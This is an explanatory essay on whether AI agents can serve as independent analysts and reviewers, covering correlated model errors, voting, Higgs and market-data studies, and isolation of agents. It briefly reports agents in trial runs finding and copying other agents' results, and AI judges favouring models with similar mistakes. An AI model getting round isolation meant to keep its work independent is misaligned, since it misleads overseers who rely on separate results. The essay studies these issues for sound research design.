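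Finally, the score applies only to the frozen program. If physicists run that program on real data and find a background that was missing from every sealed world, they have to change the program. They can test the new version on the sealed worlds, but nobody can tell from a good score whether they chose the change because they liked its effect on the real result.

Several sound programs may give somewhat different answers on the same real data. Suppose an agent has ten equally good programs that would all pass the test, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. If it runs all ten and reports the highest answer, the result will be too high by about 1.1 times the stated uncertainty on average. A collaboration would therefore still need to hide the real result, for example with a secret offset, until it had settled on one program and tested it on the secret test data.

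## Do several AI analysts count as separate teams?

A collaboration can cheaply run several AI agents on the same data and easily keep them from communicating. But the agents may have been trained on the same texts, read the same papers and received the same instructions, so they can make the same mistakes without any contact. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent teams, though disagreement still shows the collaboration that its result depends on the choice of analysis.

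### What isolated agents still share

An agent usually starts a run with no memory of other runs, but that does not guarantee separation. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, report that agents in their trial runs found and copied other agents' results. For the main experiment, they put each agent in a closed software environment where it could read the data but not other agents' work.

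Isolation prevents copying but leaves other common causes of error in place:

| Arrangement | Training data | Retrieved papers | Software | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Same | Usually same | Same | Same |
| One model, varied instructions | Same | Usually same | Usually same | Different |
| Models from different companies | Overlapping | Usually same | Usually same | Usually same |
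| People and AI agents | Partly overlapping | Often same | Can differ | Can differ |

Copies of one model given the same instructions differ only by chance, because the model picks each word partly at random. One copy may make a coding error that another avoids, but both will tend to repeat a misconception from their training. Varied instructions can lead the copies to different methods, but only to ones the model learned in training and would rate as reasonable.

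Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public internet, and a collaboration will usually give them the same prompt and papers. It may also require them to use the same software. Just Furnish Context, the system whose agents analysed ALEPH and CMS data, requires particular packages for statistical fits and forbids some common alternatives. A fault in a required package could affect every analysis, whichever model wrote it.

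Members of a human team have different training and may know methods that the agents never try. But the team is no longer separate if its members read an agent's draft before choosing their own method.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. On another, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, but some unrelated models also agreed closely. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than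 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

Such errors limit what a vote can achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

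Models can also get the same questions wrong because those questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data from both leaderboards and allowed for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If nearly all the models have the same blind spot, the questions affected by it are rated as hard, which hides the shared error. They conclude that it is impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

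Four AI agents may agree on a wrong answer because their training gave them the same blind spot or because the question is hard. The cause makes little difference to a collaboration deciding whether to trust their agreement, but it matters more when choosing a remedy. A human team might avoid the blind spot, but it would probably struggle with a hard question too.

### Do stronger models share more of their errors?

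Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges of which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs of answers, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. Pairs of these models erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been unrelated. For five small open-weight models, the average correlation was 0.20. Using leading models from different companies hardly helped, since their errors were about as correlated as those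 of three Gemini models.

Part of the high correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong for 4% of the pairs and every model judges those pairs correctly, so all the models are marked wrong on them. If each model also makes its own unrelated mistakes on another 4% of the pairs, the calculated correlation is about 0.48. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels made little difference for the weaker models, but that is because those models make so many mistakes of their own.

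The trend also did not hold for every group. On a second set of questions, the Gemini models were about as correlated as the small open-weight ones. Stronger models probably share more of their errors, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### What thirty estimates are worth

The formula for the worth of *n* correlated estimates, *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*], uses the correlation *r* between numerical errors, not how often two models pick the same wrong option. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured this correlation in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to know exactly. They measured each error in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1.

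The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, and those of two answers from different models 0.591. Four different models are therefore worth

4 / (1 + 3 × 0.591) ≈ 1.44

independent estimates, and four copies of one model are worth 1.08. With thirty answers, the figures rise only to 1.65 and 1.10.

Discussion brought the agents' answers closer together but did not make them much more accurate. Each agent first answered alone, then saw the others' answers and could revise its own in two further rounds. By the end, the spread within a team had fallen by 93%, but the error common to all its members had hardly changed.

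These correlations may not apply to a physics analysis. The models were small and answered from general knowledge, without data or tools. The correlation also describes errors across many questions, some of which all the models got badly wrong. On any single question, one model's answers scattered independently around its typical answer. Agents that analyse real data can correct a false belief by checking it against that data, but they can also all misread the data in the same way.

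Other studies give a range of values, partly because they measure different things. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models on 568 yes-or-no questions. This figure is too high for the present purpose because even sensible forecasts can produce shared errors. If three forecasters each give an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, all three are off by 70 points. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product descriptions, found a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Its 21 votes were worth about 2.6 independent ones, although the panel still did better than any single judge. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

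### One hundred and fifty agents and one market

Studies in which AI agents analyse real data are closer to the work of a collaboration, but the right answer is usually unknown. These studies measure how much the agents' methods and results differ.

Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents (100 running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6) ten years of trading records for a fund that follows the US stock market. Each agent separately estimated how six properties of the market had changed. One property was trading volume, which can reasonably be measured in dollars or in shares. Agents that counted dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%.

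The model strongly affected the choice of method. To measure how efficiently the market set prices, 87% of the Sonnet agents tested whether one price change predicted the next, while all 50 Opus agents compared price swings over shorter and longer periods. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 agents on OpenAI's Codex, and 34 of them measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The middle half of the volume estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points for Claude and 1.7 for Codex. A researcher who had run only Codex would have seen close agreement and might never have learned that the answer depended on the definition of volume.

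The experiment followed the design of an earlier study in which 164 human teams answered similar questions about a different market. The spreads are not directly comparable because the data differ, but the methods are. All 150 Claude agents fitted a straight trend line. None worked with relative changes, the method 58% of the human teams had chosen. If four human teams were picked at random, the chance that none had used that method would be only about 3%. The agents may have chosen trend lines partly because their instructions were to find an average change per year, which suggests that approach.

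The agents then received written reviews from other AI agents, and 42% changed how they measured something, but the spread of results stayed almost the same. Finally, they saw the five top-rated reports. Among agents that ended up using the same kind of measure, the spread often fell by 80% or more, but they seemed to be imitating the reports. For volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

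Bertran and colleagues told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, which avoided disagreements about definitions. Even so, analyses that passed the AI check for errors gave both positive and negative answers to a question about television news and political views. Given identical instructions, the four models also differed in how often they declared a hypothesis supported, by a wide margin on two of the three datasets. One of these was the red-card data, but comparing the agents' spread with that of the 29 human teams would be misleading, because those teams had been free to choose what to estimate. The range of methods was also hard to describe in advance. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 analysis choices recovered in that study did not fit its prepared categories.

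The immigration study by Miao and colleagues allows a closer comparison, since 42 human teams had analysed the same data. Estimates differed less between agents with opposing beliefs than between human teams with opposing beliefs. But the agents' confidence, measured by dividing each estimate by its uncertainty, differed far more, with a gap of 5.7 between the two groups of agents and 0.6 between the two groups of people. AI teams' results can therefore vary more or less than human teams' results, depending on the AI teams' instructions and on what is compared.

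### Six reviewers from one model

In Just Furnish Context, AI agents also act as a collaboration's internal reviewers. Moreno and colleagues describe six reviewers and an arbiter, all running on Claude Opus 4.8.

- The physics reviewer looks for errors in the physics, as an outside referee would.
- The critical reviewer checks the analysis line by line against the system's written rules and against published analyses.
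- The constructive reviewer suggests improvements and alternative methods.
- Three others check the plots, the references and the layout of the final document.

The arbiter weighs the reports and decides whether the analysis may proceed. It is not allowed to overrule certain automatic warnings from the plot checker, such as a warning about a negative number of events.

The physics reviewer receives only the original prompt and the work under review, not the rulebook, the checklists or any earlier reviews. If the rulebook leaves out an important check, the critical reviewer may leave it out too, but the physics reviewer might still notice that it is missing. Both reviewers have the same training, however, so withholding the rules cannot help catch a mistake that this training leads them to accept.

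The panel did catch errors. A draft on radiation inside jets claimed that the data ruled out the standard simulations "at high significance". The reviewers traced this claim to an oversimplified treatment of correlated uncertainties and forced a revision. But they let through the arbitrary 35% allowance for the top-quark background in the Higgs analysis.

An AI reviewer may also be too lenient towards models similar to itself. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. A reviewer built on the same model as the analyst seems especially prone to this bias, though they did not study physics reviews.

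Moreno and colleagues do not measure how many errors the panel misses. A collaboration could measure this by planting known mistakes in finished analyses, much as LIGO planted fake signals, and recording which reviewers notice them. Repeating the test with reviewers from another company would show whether both groups miss the same mistakes.

### One Higgs measurement, three models

Moreno and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 measure the Higgs-to-tau signal strength, which the Standard Model predicts to be 1, and it obtained 1.20 ± 1.13. They then repeated the measurement with two other models, using the same prompt, rules and data. An agent running on GPT-5.5 also got a value near or somewhat above 1. Claude Fable 5 got a negative value, still within about one standard deviation of the prediction.

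Moreno and colleagues call the three results compatible, but the error bars are so wide that the results could differ widely and still be compatible. All three agents analysed the same collisions, so chance fluctuations in the data should have affected their results similarly. Yet the Opus and Fable results differ by more than 1.2, which is more than the entire signal the Standard Model predicts. The result can therefore depend heavily on how an agent carries out the analysis.

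Each model ran only once, so the results do not show that the choice of model caused the difference. Moreno and colleagues warn that the same prompt can lead to markedly different strategies from one run to the next, and the result of the Opus run changed by 0.86 after unblinding. To separate the effect of the model from chance, a collaboration would have to run each model perhaps ten times and compare the spread of each model's results with the differences between models.

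### Affordable checks or false reassurance?

Few ordinary studies have the resources for even one extra human team. The study of 164 human teams took about 27 person-years, while Gao and Xiao's 150 agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, or roughly $10 each. Separate agents can also find mistakes that one agent makes by chance. When Gao and Xiao used AI agents to re-examine ten published papers, separate reviewing agents found five errors in the new code that would have made the results untrustworthy, and about 40 other major problems. In one case, an agent had called an invalid procedure a randomisation test. The reviewing agents caught the most serious mistakes before the human reviewers did.

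For those papers, Gao and Xiao gave agents different tasks instead of just collecting answers from many of them. One agent listed the possible choices at each step, another rejected the indefensible ones before anyone had seen a result, and a third ran the remaining combinations. The median cost was $56 per paper. All ten original results could be reproduced, but for two of the papers none of the alternative analyses supported the published conclusion at the required level of significance. Failing this strict test does not prove a paper wrong, but it shows that the conclusion depends on choices readers might want to question.

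The case against relying on AI teams is that readers may mistake a large number of agents for a large amount of evidence. If a paper truthfully stated that 50 isolated agents had all chosen the same method, as the Opus agents did, a reader might conclude that no other method was reasonable. Gao and Xiao's list of choices has a similar weakness, because a method that no agent proposes is never tried.

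Both arguments are sound, but they concern different outcomes. If agents with the same training and the same data reach different conclusions, the result probably depends on how the data were analyzed, and learning this costs only a few dollars. If they agree, the result may be robust, or the agents may share a mistake, so AI teams are better at exposing a fragile result than at confirming a sound one.

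### Where to spend the money

Using different models adds more independence than running more copies of the same model. With Fortuna and Bertalanič's correlations, one run from each of three models is equivalent to 1.37 independent estimates. Running each model ten times costs ten times as much and raises that to only 1.43. Two or three runs per model are still useful, because they show whether an agent's result is stable.

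A collaboration should also vary what it gives the agents. Different people could write the instructions, one agent could work without the published analyses, and another could use different software. These changes are easy to make, but the collaboration shouldn't assume they help much without testing them. In *SynthAVE*, a new prompt added less independent information than a new model family.

A weaker model can add independence too, but it should not get an equal vote. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Yet on the 400 pairs, a majority vote of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a larger panel that included the small models. A collaboration could instead treat the weaker model's disagreement as a reason to investigate.

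Scarce human time is probably best spent having an expert list the methods worth trying before seeing any of the agents' work. This takes far less time than a full second analysis, and the agents can carry out the listed methods. In the market study, such a list would probably have included the relative changes that every Claude agent overlooked. For a result that is important or hard to repeat, a complete human analysis is still worth doing.

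Whatever the mix, the collaboration should keep the agents isolated until they submit their work and compare their results under a common hidden offset. It can also estimate how correlated their errors are by running the finished programs on the same simulated datasets with secret answers, like those in *HEP-Ex-Bench*. Chance fluctuations in each dataset push all the programs' results the same way, so the collaboration should subtract the error of a trusted reference analysis before calculating the correlation. The remaining correlation would reflect the agents' mistakes on the task itself, so it would suit the formula much better than a number borrowed from Fermi questions.
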